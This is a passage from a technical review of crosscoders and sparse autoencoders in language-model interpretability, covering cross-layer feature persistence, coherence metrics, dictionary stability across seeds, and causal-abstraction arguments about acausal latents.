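The single-token result also affects how we read the crosscoder's norm profiles, because each profile is fitted to all tokens at once. If a feature appears abruptly at layer 6 on some tokens and layer 10 on others, the fitted norm will rise gradually between those layers even though the feature doesn't grow gradually on any token.

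### Matching latents from separate dictionaries

Researchers have also estimated persistence by training an SAE on each layer and pairing the latents. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) did this for the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. To match two layers, the researchers found the one-to-one pairing that minimized the total squared difference between the paired latents' weights. They then used a language model to compare automatically generated descriptions of the two latents in a pair and judge whether they had the same meaning.

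Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity of the descriptions declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. Up to about layer 10, almost no pairs were rated "same".

The early result probably reflects the dictionaries as much as the model. The SAEs at layers 2, 3 and 4 had average L0 values of 141, 59 and 125, so neighbouring dictionaries divided up the activations very differently. When Balagansky and colleagues switched to SAEs with more similar L0 values, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better. One-to-one pairing also matches every latent to another, even when its feature has only just appeared.

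Generated descriptions can mislead too. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) lists a pair of latents from layers 1 and 2 with a similarity score of 0.458. One description mentions "cant" and "cantonment", and the other mentions "Cantonese". A judge would call these different, but both latents may simply respond to the letters "cant".

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped the one-to-one rule and asked where each latent in a layer's output came from. They compared its decoder direction with those of latents in the previous layer's output, the MLP's output and the attention output. They call a latent "translated" (carried over) if it has a close match only in the previous layer, "newborn" if it has one only in the MLP or attention output, and "processed"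 if it has one in the previous layer and in the MLP or attention output. Some latents have no close match in any of the three places.

They then checked which of the matched latents were active at the same time, again in Gemma 2 2B. Up to layer 5, the latents' origins were mostly uncertain, and layers 6 to 15 had a fairly stable mix of origins. From layer 16 on, a growing share of latents came from the previous layer alone, and fewer came from the MLP alone after a bump at layer 18. Later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features and carry more old ones forward. However, the method matches latents by direction, so it would count a feature as new if an MLP relayed it in a different direction. Directions agreed only weakly in the pre/post-MLP crosscoder, so this error could affect many relayed features.

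The Gemma 3 dictionaries include crosscoders that cover four layers of a single model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. McDougall and colleagues used the weakly causal design and, to save compute, built the starting weights from single-layer SAEs. Combining latents from the four layers produced many that represented roughly the same concept, so they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they kept, excluded its closest counterparts in later layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the four layers are 7, 13, 17 and 22, so some concepts evidently persisted across gaps of at least four layers. This agrees with the five-layer estimate for Gemma 2.

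The decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting values during training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations of what the crosscoder needs. But training began from those latents and let each one read only a single layer, so it was unlikely to find features that several layers compute together. The researchers still list matching persistent features across adjacent layers as an open problem.

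The crosscoder in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) finds latents shared between models, not between layers. It takes its input from the stream after layer 15 in a reasoning model and in its base model, although Demou and colleagues cite the study as a use of crosscoders within a single model. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues found latents that raise or lower the reasoning model's probability of writing "wait", and steering with some of them made the model start over or express uncertainty.

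### Three explanations for gradual growth

Suppose that a feature has strength 0.6 after layer 8 and 1.0 after layer 9, on the same token. It represents the combination of two simpler features, its ingredients, which are already in the stream. At least three processes could produce these numbers:

- **Joint computation.** Both layers detect the ingredients. Layer 8 writes 0.6 of the feature and layer 9 independently writes the other 0.4.
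- **Amplification.** Layer 8 computes the feature. Layer 9 reads the result and adds another two-thirds of it, or 0.4, in the same direction.
- **Relaying.** Layer 8 computes the feature. Layer 9 reads the result and writes a copy of length 0.8 at right angles, which gives a total length of $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.0$.

The norm profiles are identical. Only joint computation is cross-layer superposition, one of the main reasons for building crosscoders in the first place, so it matters which process is at work. Interventions on the stream between the two layers could separate them:

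| | Layer 9's contribution if we remove what layer 8 wrote | Layer 9's contribution if we remove the ingredients after layer 8 has run | Direction of layer 9's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | Remains | Disappears | Same or new |
| Amplification | Disappears | Remains | Same |
| Relaying | Disappears | Remains | New |

We would have to measure layer 9's own output, because a crosscoder latent's activation mixes evidence from both layers. We would need both interventions because models can partly compensate for damage. If layer 9 makes up for the missing contribution from layer 8, the first intervention alone would make amplification look like joint computation. A layer may also compute part of a feature and amplify the rest.

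The experiment by Laptev and colleagues comes closest to this test. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed a latent's matched predecessor from the activations and checked whether the latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked better than removing a random one of the top five. Removing one predecessor had less effect when a latent had several active predecessors than when it had only one.

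This supports the view that the stream and the MLP both contribute to some latents, but all three explanations predict that. Some of the effect is also nearly automatic, because subtracting a direction from the previous layer's output also reduces what the residual connection carries to the next layer, so a latent there with nearly the same direction must weaken. It would be more informative to measure whether the MLP still writes its share after the feature, or the features it is computed from, are removed from the MLP's input.

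The shared cluster in the pre/post-MLP crosscoder is similarly ambiguous. If layers 8 and 9 compute a feature jointly, the feature is already partly present when layer 9's MLP adds the rest, so its latent would land in the shared cluster along with those of amplified and relayed features. The weak agreement between directions suggests that features are not usually just amplified. Relaying currently has the most support because it explains both the weak agreement and the drift, and it also fits the linear path in the Gemma 3 transcoders. Joint computation remains possible, but none of these results specifically supports it.

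## Does each shared unit really draw on many layers?

A latent that writes to eight layers might get its activation from all eight or almost entirely from one. Demou and colleagues devised two scores to distinguish these cases.

### Two ways to count layers

Norm coherence counts the layers a latent writes to. If $N_i^{\ell}$ is the length of latent $i$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$, then

$$c_i^{\text{n}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} N_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} N_i^{\ell}}.$$

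The score is 1 for a latent that writes to a single layer, and it equals the number of layers if the latent's decoder norm is the same in every layer. For example, a latent with a decoder norm of 1 in each of four layers scores $4/1 = 4$.

Functional coherence has the same form but uses the latent's dependence on each layer instead of its norms. To measure it, one replaces layer $\ell$'s vector with zeros at the crosscoder's input, leaves the other layers alone and computes the latent again. Write $z_i(x)$ for the original activation and $z_i(M_\ell x)$ for the activation with layer $\ell$ zeroed. The dependence is the average relative change, and the score is built from it as before:

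$$S_i^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(M_\ell x)}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|, \qquad c_i^{\text{f}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}.$$

Suppose that, for the latent with four equal norms, zeroing the first layer changes the activation by 90% and zeroing any one of the other three changes it by 10%. Its functional coherence is $(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/0.9 = 1.33$, so the latent reads mostly from one layer even though it writes equally to all four.

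The constant $\epsilon$, set at $10^{-8}$, only prevents division by zero. The average makes sense only over tokens on which the latent was already active. If zeroing a layer activated a latent that had been inactive, dividing the change by $10^{-8}$ would give a number large enough to dominate the average.

### Wide decoders, narrow encoders

Demou and colleagues trained their crosscoders on eight middle layers, so both scores can range from 1 to 8. On Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder had an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of about 2.

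These numbers are compatible because one describes the decoder and the other the encoder. If a feature persists through eight layers, a latent can read it wherever it is clearest and write it to all eight. The result counts against the idea that most latents combine partial evidence from many layers, which we would expect if cross-layer superposition were common. It doesn't show whether the latents respect the order of the layers, because a latent that reads the first layer and writes to the next seven gets the same functional coherence as one that reads the last layer and writes back to the previous seven.

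Demou and colleagues regard the low scores as a failure, since latents that depend on one layer tend to detect surface patterns. Their examples come from a modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, whose functional coherence varies more widely:

| What the latent responds to | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of advocacy ("lobbying", "pleaded") | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| US states and cities | 6.9 | 6.7 |
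| Supernatural beings and powers | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Short fragments of words | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Closing braces | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Norm coherence barely distinguishes the concepts from the surface patterns, while functional coherence separates them completely. But the examples were chosen from the two extremes of one dictionary.

For a broader comparison, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, classify latents based on the tokens that activated them most. In the standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, it classed 405 latents as concepts and 6,624 as surface patterns. In the modified one, it classed 3,319 as concepts and 4,153 as surface patterns. Across the four models, the number of concept latents rose by a factor of 3 to 13, though the number of surface latents also rose in three of them. The researchers warn that an inexpensive model isn't always reliable at making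 this distinction.

They also tested whether single latents could classify text. For each of six tasks, such as identifying a programming language or the sentiment of a review, they picked the latent that best separated the classes on training examples and scored it on new ones. The F1 score combines the share of true cases that the latent catches with the share of its detections that are correct. Each cell below gives the average F1 score out of 100, followed by the squared reconstruction error:

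| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7; 0.53 | 67.6; 0.64 | 78.3; 0.32 | 73.5; 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0; 0.03 | 47.4; 0.05 | 74.3; 0.03 | 68.1; 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6; 0.22 | 47.0; 0.31 | 78.4; 0.22 | 71.2; 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8; 1.58 | 51.2; 3.29 | 81.9; 2.03 | 73.0; 2.07 |

The standard crosscoder did far worse than SAEs on three models. It did slightly better than them on GPT-2 Small, mostly because of one dataset, EuroParl, where it scored 85.0 and the SAEs scored 67.4. Each crosscoder result comes from a single training run.

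### Making latents read more layers

The last two columns are for the factorised masked crosscoder, or fmxcoder, which Demou and colleagues designed to correct two weaknesses of the standard version. First, the standard loss adds up the errors layer by layer, so nothing ties a latent's weights in one layer to its weights in another. Second, the loss doesn't penalise a latent for depending on a single layer.

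Factorisation addresses the independent weights. Stack the encoder matrices of all the layers into one block of numbers with three axes, for the entries of the activation vector, the latents and the layers. A standard crosscoder learns every number in this block separately. The fmxcoder instead learns a small matrix for each entry $j$, each latent $i$ and each layer $\ell$, and computes the weight from their product:

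$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \text{Tr}(A_j\,B_i\,C_\ell).$$

Tr denotes the trace, the sum of the product's diagonal entries. In the version for Gemma 2 2B, each latent's matrix $B_i$ has 17,440 entries and each layer's matrix $C_\ell$ has 384. The eight layer matrices therefore contain only 3,072 of the encoder's roughly 301 million parameters, and all 16,384 latents share them. Any change to $B_i$ alters the latent's directions in all eight layers. The decoder has the same structure, and the total size is close to that of the standard crosscoder.

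Masking discourages latents from depending on a single layer. For each training token, each layer has a 5% chance of being dropped from the fmxcoder's input, but the fmxcoder must still reconstruct all eight. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer, since $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$. A latent that reads only one layer loses all its activation on 5% of its tokens, whereas one that draws equally on all eight usually loses at most an eighth. If we ignore biases, the expected squared loss of activation is 0.05 times the squared activation for the first latent and about 0.008 times for the second.

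On Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed near 2 with masking alone and with factorisation alone, even when the researchers cut the number of parameters to an eighth. Using both roughly doubled it. The researchers think that masking a standard crosscoder adjusts a latent's weights only for layers it already uses. The ReLU may contribute. If the masked layer was the latent's only source of input, the latent switches off and gets no gradient on that token to strengthen its weights for other layers. With factorised weights, updates made on other tokens also change the latent's directions in layers it doesn't yet use. Neighbouring layers have similar contents, so the new directions have a good chance of picking up the same feature.

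The gains in classification don't seem to come from drawing on more layers. The factorised version without masking had the best F1 score on every model, yet on Pythia-410M its functional coherence was no higher than the standard crosscoder's. Adding masking raised functional coherence on that model but lowered F1 on all four models, by 5 to 9 points. The language-model judge compared only the fully modified version with the standard one, so we don't know which change produced the additional concept latents. Masking also trains latents to withstand the disruption that functional coherence measures, so it should raise that score even if the latents are no closer to the network's own features.

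### What does zeroing a layer measure?

Zeroing a layer removes more than information about the token, because no real token gives a vector of zeros in the middle of a transformer. Suppose layer 8 adds 10 to a latent's sum on every token, the bias subtracts 10, and layer 9 adds 2 when the feature is present. The latent's activation is then 2, and zeroing either layer switches it off. The latent therefore gets a functional coherence of 2, even though layer 8 adds the same amount whether or not the feature is present. If we instead replaced each layer's vector with its average, only layer 9 would matter and the score would be about 1.

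The bias can change the score even when the layers contribute in fixed proportions. If four layers contribute 3, 1, 1 and 1 and there is no bias, the activation is 6. Zeroing the first layer halves the activation, and zeroing any other layer removes a sixth of it, so the score is 2. With a bias of $-5$, the activation is 1 and zeroing any of the four layers switches the latent off, so the score is 4.

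The score can also be too low. A latent that detects what layer 9 has just added might get $+5$ from layer 9 and $-4$ from layer 8, for an activation of 1. Zeroing layer 9 changes the activation by 100%. Zeroing layer 8 raises it to 5, a change of 400%. The functional coherence is $(1 + 4)/4 = 1.25$, close to the minimum, even though the latent depends on both layers.

A more basic difficulty is that neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. Suppose a feature, when present, has a strength of 2 in both layer 8 and layer 9. An encoder could read layer 8 alone, layer 9 alone, or both at half weight. The activation is 2 and the reconstruction is the same in all three cases, but the functional coherence is 1 in the first two and 2 in the third. The data therefore don't determine how many layers the latent should read. Masking during training favours the even split, but that doesn't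 make it a better description of the network.

All of this concerns what drives the crosscoder's encoder. Zeroing a layer at the crosscoder's input happens after the network has run, so the score can't show whether the network uses what the latent represents.

### Is there one right dictionary?

The choice between layers is an example of the identifiability problem, the question of whether data determine a dictionary uniquely. Under strict conditions, they provably can. Suppose every vector is an exact sum of at most $k$ out of $m$ directions, and no two different codes with at most $k$ active entries give the same vector. A theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) then guarantees that a suitable set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ samples has only one sparse coding, apart from the order and scale of the directions. For 100 directions with two active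 at a time, that is about 49 million samples. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives more practical guarantees, showing that noisy data can still reveal some or all of the directions even if we overestimate how many there are.

These guarantees concern the sparsest possible codes, which can be hard to compute. The encoder of an SAE or crosscoder only approximates them, with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that such an encoder isn't expressive enough to find the usual sparse codes, and adds that nobody understands well whether trained SAE dictionaries meet the conditions for uniqueness. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a theorem on full recovery by SAEs, but it covers the limit in which features are so sparse that two are almost never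 active at once. A crosscoder for a language model may have dozens of active latents per token.

Tang and colleagues proved that a perfect reconstruction needn't recover any true feature. They also tested recovery on synthetic data, packing 1,000 known features into 768 dimensions, with each feature absent 99% of the time. They counted a feature as recovered if a latent's encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. An SAE that keeps only its largest activations recovered 84.9% of the features, and a crosscoder recovered 56.4%. Many of the crosscoder's misses were narrow, since the average similarity between a feature and its best match was 0.940. But even when the true features exist and are simple directions, a crosscoder may find little more than half of them accurately.

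### Would another training run find the same latents?

Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model, but researchers can at least train a second dictionary from a different random seed and check whether the same latents appear. They usually count two latents as the same if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Results for SAEs vary widely, partly because the SAEs differ in size and amount of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents matched across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents that matched fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 54.5% with 32,768. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 15% of labelled latents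 were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after a billion.

Unstable latents aren't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable ones mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them did little harm. Together, they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so training seems to find that region reliably but divide it into different latents each time.

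The most direct evidence on crosscoders is in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the models studied, they caused 70% to 99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction, the first principal component.

Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B with three seeds. They ranked the latents by how much the reconstruction worsened without them, then checked how many of the top 50 had a match in another run:

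| Training method | Top 50 latents shared | All latents shared |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.7% | 72.7% |
| Dominant direction handled separately in each layer | 93.0% | 71.8% |
| Random direction handled separately in each layer | 3.3% | – |

Only one or two of the 50 latents that mattered most for reconstruction reappeared in another run. When the researchers removed each layer's dominant component before encoding and added it back afterwards, 46 or 47 reappeared. The unexplained share of the variance outside those components also fell, from 35.0% to 27.4%. Giving each layer its own scale didn't help. A crosscoder trained on two identical copies of layer 12 had the same problem, so combining different layers didn't cause it.

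For example, suppose the dominant component is $(100, 0)$. One latent with direction $(1, 0)$ can reconstruct it. So can two latents with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each with an activation of 62.5, because their second entries cancel. Infinitely many other pairs and larger groups also work, and each run can settle on a different one. The latents in these groups also look important, because removing one can cause a large error. Removing the first latent of the pair above leaves $(50, -37.5)$, which has only half the signal and a large second entry that should be zero.

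The crosscoder test used one model and only about three million distinct training tokens, so the overall level of agreement could well change with more data. But the dominant direction clearly matters, because handling it separately fixed the top of the ranking on the same data. This fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that most of the contribution comes from stable latents. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan studied, latents that shared the dominant component in this way made up only about 1% of the dictionary, so a random sample would contain few of them.

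Massive activations may have affected the fmxcoder comparisons too. Demou and colleagues report that the standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M explained 98.6% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors was only 0.870. A dominant direction could produce this gap, because reconstructing that direction well would explain most of the variance. Zeroing a layer removes its dominant component, so functional coherence may partly reflect that removal.

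### Layer-specific latents that the penalty creates

Penalising the sum of the activations discourages groups of cancelling latents. In the example, the single latent has an activation of 100, while the pair's activations sum to 125. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a GPT-2 SAE that kept its 64 largest activations, the share of top-50 latents that matched across seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. In crosscoders, however, the usual form of this penalty also depends on decoder norms and can make a shared feature look specific to one source.

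Minder and colleagues studied this effect in crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They identified two ways a latent can look exclusive to the chat model even though the base model also has the feature. In complete shrinkage, the feature is weaker in the base model, and the penalty pushes its decoder vector there to zero, leaving the feature in the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. This can happen because the summed penalty can be the same for two exclusive latents as for one shared latent.

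To detect both problems, they measured how well each supposedly exclusive latent could explain the base model's activations. For latent $j$ with activation $f_j$ and chat decoder vector $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, they found the scale $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_x \big\|\beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

and divided it by the corresponding scale for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Repeating the fit on the base model's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling. Of the 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model under the older penalty, most failed the test. With BatchTopK, most of the latents that looked exclusive passed.

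The same thing can happen between layers. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 with different penalties and counted a latent as exclusive if one layer had more than 90% of its total decoder norm. With summed norms and about 620 active latents per token, 7.1% of latents were exclusive to layer 16. That share was 1.1% with a stronger penalty and about 63 active latents per token. The joint norm and TopK produced no exclusive latents. These counts come from one seed, but they show that the number of layer-specific latents depends heavily on the training method. The zero counts could also be wrong, since the joint norm and TopK do little to stop a latent from writing weakly to a layer where its feature is absent.

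Remedies designed for comparing two models don't transfer easily to comparing layers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features, gave each the same decoder vector in both models and cut their penalty to between 10% and 20% of the usual level. The remaining latents, exclusive to one model, became less dense and easier to interpret. But a latent's direction often drifts between layers, so one fixed vector would fit many shared features badly. Drift also weakens the test by Minder and colleagues, which checks whether a latent's direction from one model is present in the activations of the other. The same test on layers could miss a feature that is present in both but changes direction between them.

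## Can a code computed from later layers name a cause of what those layers do?

Suppose a crosscoder latent reappears in every training run and really does read layers 1 to 8. It can count as a cause of what happens after layer 8, under conditions that we can state fairly exactly. It usually can't count as a cause of what happens in layers 2 to 8, because its activation may reflect information that hadn't reached the token at that point. A diagram of the network with an arrow from this latent to something in layer 3 would therefore usually be wrong. The main exception is a feature that is already there in layer 1 and that the residual stream simply carries along.

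### A forward pass as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. For a transformer, the variables can be the residual stream vectors. Write $h^l_t$ for the vector at token $t$ after layer $l$. Its rule is

$$h^l_t = F^l\big(h^{l-1}_1, \dots, h^{l-1}_t\big),$$

where $F^l$ includes both the layer's attention and its MLP. The model has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first, with everything else fixed, can change the second. Here every arrow runs from one layer to the next, so following the arrows never leads back to the start. For a given prompt the rules have exactly one solution, which is the ordinary forward pass.

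An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and leaves all the other rules alone. Ablation and steering are interventions in this sense. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) apply this framework to interpretability in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that researchers can measure and set every low-level variable of a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. So a dispute over whether a latent is a cause is about whether a summary of known facts behaves like a variable that we could intervene on.

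Interventionist theories define causes through interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses versions by Judea Pearl and James Woodward. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Woodward adds that the intervention must affect Y only through X and must be independent of Y's other causes. A trial of a drug's effect on mood would fail this test if the pill's pleasant taste cheered patients up, because the pill could then affect their mood even if the drug did nothing.

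### When can a summary be a cause?

A latent is a function of activations, much as total cholesterol is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which helps prevent it. In a hypothetical example from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines treat each kind as either low or high, and call the total "medium" if exactly one is high. The risk of heart disease is then 0.8 if the high one is LDL and 0.1 if it is HDL. The effect of setting total cholesterol to medium is therefore undefined until we specify how to do it, and Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A clinical trial might not reveal the problem, because it would measure only the effect of its particular diet or drug.

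They then change the numbers so that the risk is 0.3 in both cases. Total cholesterol now has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on a separate disease that depends on HDL alone.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this idea into a general condition. Let $\tau$ be the function that turns a low-level state into a high-level one, and let $\omega$ match each allowed low-level intervention $i$ with a high-level intervention. For a system without randomness, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if

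$$\tau\big(\text{low-level outcome of } i\big) = \text{high-level outcome of } \omega(i)$$

for every allowed $i$. We can intervene on the network and then summarise the result, or intervene on the summary and work out what follows, and the answers must agree. Every high-level intervention also needs at least one low-level intervention that carries it out. And if we can add one low-level change on top of another without undoing the first, the same must hold for their high-level counterparts. When all this is true, Rubenstein and colleagues argue, we can treat the high-level variables as causal entities and not just as functions of the "truly" causal ones.

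Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found this definition too loose. If each model has only one possible input and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other. In their stricter definitions, $\tau$ itself determines which interventions match. Their example has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a high-level model that contains only each group's total. Fixing all 33 votes in a group sets its total, but fixing a single vote doesn't correspond to any high-level intervention, because the total can still vary.

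Beckers and Halpern's strictest definition, constructive abstraction, also requires each high-level variable to summarise its own separate group of low-level variables. They expect this definition to be the most useful in practice. Geiger and colleagues use it for interpretability, with the network as the low-level model and the proposed explanation as the high-level one. They also define approximate versions, because most explanations of a trained network can't be expected to match it exactly.

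### The argument against acausal latents

The objection to acausal crosscoders rests on three premises:

1. Nothing in a forward pass can cause what an earlier layer has already computed.
2. An acausal latent's activation depends on later layers.
3. An explanation that includes the latent treats it as a cause of activity in the layers it reconstructs.

If all three hold, the explanation must be wrong about every layer except perhaps the last.

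Premise 1 is true within a single forward pass. When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the next input, so late layers at one token can influence early layers at the next. But a crosscoder latent combines the layers of one token, and that token's late layers cannot influence its early ones.

Premise 2 is true of the design but not of every latent. The low functional coherence of the Pythia-410M crosscoder suggests that many latents depend mainly on one or two layers. If those are the first layers where the feature appears, later layers hardly affect the latent. Even when the encoder reads a late layer, that layer may contain no information that wasn't available earlier, since only attention can bring new information to a token. The premise matters when a latent depends on information that attention brings in after the first layer the latent reconstructs.

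A small example shows what happens then. Take one token and follow a single number in its stream through three layers. Let $x$ be 1 if this token has some property, and let $y$ be 1 if an earlier token has another. Layer 1 writes $a_1 = x$. In layer 2, attention brings in $y$, and the number stays at 1 only if both properties are present, so $a_2 = x \text{ AND } y$. Layer 3 leaves it alone, so $a_3 = a_2$. A crosscoder has the latent

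$$z = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 - 2).$$

| $x, y$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Layer 1 is identical in the first two rows, but the latent is 1 in one row and 0 in the other. The crosscoder's description of layer 1 therefore depends on what attention adds at the next layer.

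Training doesn't necessarily rule out such a latent. We can add a second latent, $w = \text{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$, which is active when $x$ is present without $y$. Then $a_1 = z + w$, $a_2 = z$ and $a_3 = z$ for every input, so the reconstruction is perfect in all three layers.

A code that respects the order of the layers would instead have one latent for $x$, which writes to layer 1, and one for "$x$ and $y$", which writes to layers 2 and 3. This code also reconstructs the layers perfectly, but when both properties are present it uses two active latents where the acausal code uses one. A dictionary that limits the number of active latents would therefore favour the acausal code. So would the joint-length penalty, which is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for the acausal code and $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$ for the ordered one. Under the summed penalty the two codes tie at 3, so none of these training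 methods favours the ordered code.

Geiger and colleagues describe a test that exposes the problem, called the interchange intervention. We run the network on one input while setting an internal variable to the value it has on another input. Suppose layer 4 outputs $a_3$, and somebody claims that $z$ is already present in layer 1 and causes this output. We run the network on $(1,1)$ and replace $a_1$ with its value from $(1,0)$. If the claim were true, the output would fall to 0. But it stays at 1, because $a_1$ is the same on both inputs.

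There are 16 ways to choose the two inputs, and the claim predicts the right output for 12 of them. In all 12, the missing information makes no difference to the output, though a score of 75% might look respectable for a real network. Swapping $a_3$ instead gives the predicted output all 16 times. Geiger and colleagues note that if the same internal state must be given two different high-level readings, the explanation isn't an abstraction of the network under that alignment. Layer 1 has this problem, since $a_1 = 1$ would have to mean both $z = 1$ and $z = 0$.

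The remaining premise, premise 3, depends on how people use the latent. The example rules out an arrow from $z$ to anything in layer 2, but not one to layer 4, which runs after everything $z$ depends on. To defend that arrow, we have to explain what it would mean to change $z$.

### Seven ways to set a latent to zero

If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ can each be 0 or 1, seven of the eight combinations give $z = 0$. Four of those seven have $a_3 = 0$, and the other three have $a_3 = 1$. So the effect of setting $z$ to 0 on layer 4 is undefined, like the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium. In an almost identical case, Beckers and Halpern warn against merging X, Y and Z into the single variable X + Y + Z if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

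Here are some of the options, starting from an input where both properties are present. The fifth column is for some other computation in layer 2 that uses $x$.

| Intervention | $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | $z$ | Layer 4 | Other use of $x$ in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | Normal |
| Set $a_1$ to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Disrupted |
| Set $a_2$ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Normal |
| Set $a_3$ to 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | Normal |
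| Set $a_1$ to 0 but hold $a_2$ and $a_3$ at 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Disrupted |

Ablating a latent in an ordinary SAE is also ambiguous, because many different activation vectors make the encoder output zero for that latent. Subtracting the decoder direction is a convention for choosing one of them. But all the candidates change the same layer. With a crosscoder, researchers must also choose which layers to change and by how much, and practical ablation methods differ in that choice.

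One remedy is to allow only states that the network reaches on some input. Rubenstein and colleagues and Beckers and Halpern make the set of allowed interventions part of the causal model, and Geiger and colleagues impose this restriction in their interchange experiments. In the example, this restriction leaves the states $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. Both states with $z = 0$ give an output of 0 in layer 4, so $z$ now has a definite effect there. It still has no definite effect on the other computation in layer 2, which works normally in only one of those two states. Similarly, in the second cholesterol example, the total has a definite effect on one disease but not on another. Asking whether a latent is a cause therefore makes little sense unless we specify the effect and the allowed interventions.

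The arrow to layer 4 remains, but at this token it runs entirely through $a_3$. Layer 4 reads only the stream after layer 3, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ can affect it only by changing that stream, either at this token or at later tokens that attended to this one before layer 4. A latent computed from layer 3 alone would explain layer 4 equally well.

A dictionary with many latents raises a further difficulty, because the latents are all computed from the same activations and we can't always set them one at a time. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with a grid of 100 by 100 black and white pixels, where one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. No intervention on the pixels fixes one count and leaves the other free to take any value, so we can only set the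 two together. The same is true of the latents $z$ and $w$. With values of 0 and 1, setting $w$ to 1 requires $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$, which forces $z$ to 0.

Geiger and colleagues address overlap of this kind by changing coordinates. If two features lie along directions tilted relative to a layer's axes, one can rotate the axes until each feature has its own axis, intervene on one feature, and rotate back. This requires a one-to-one translation between the old variables and the new ones, which a dictionary usually lacks because it has far more latents than the activations have dimensions.

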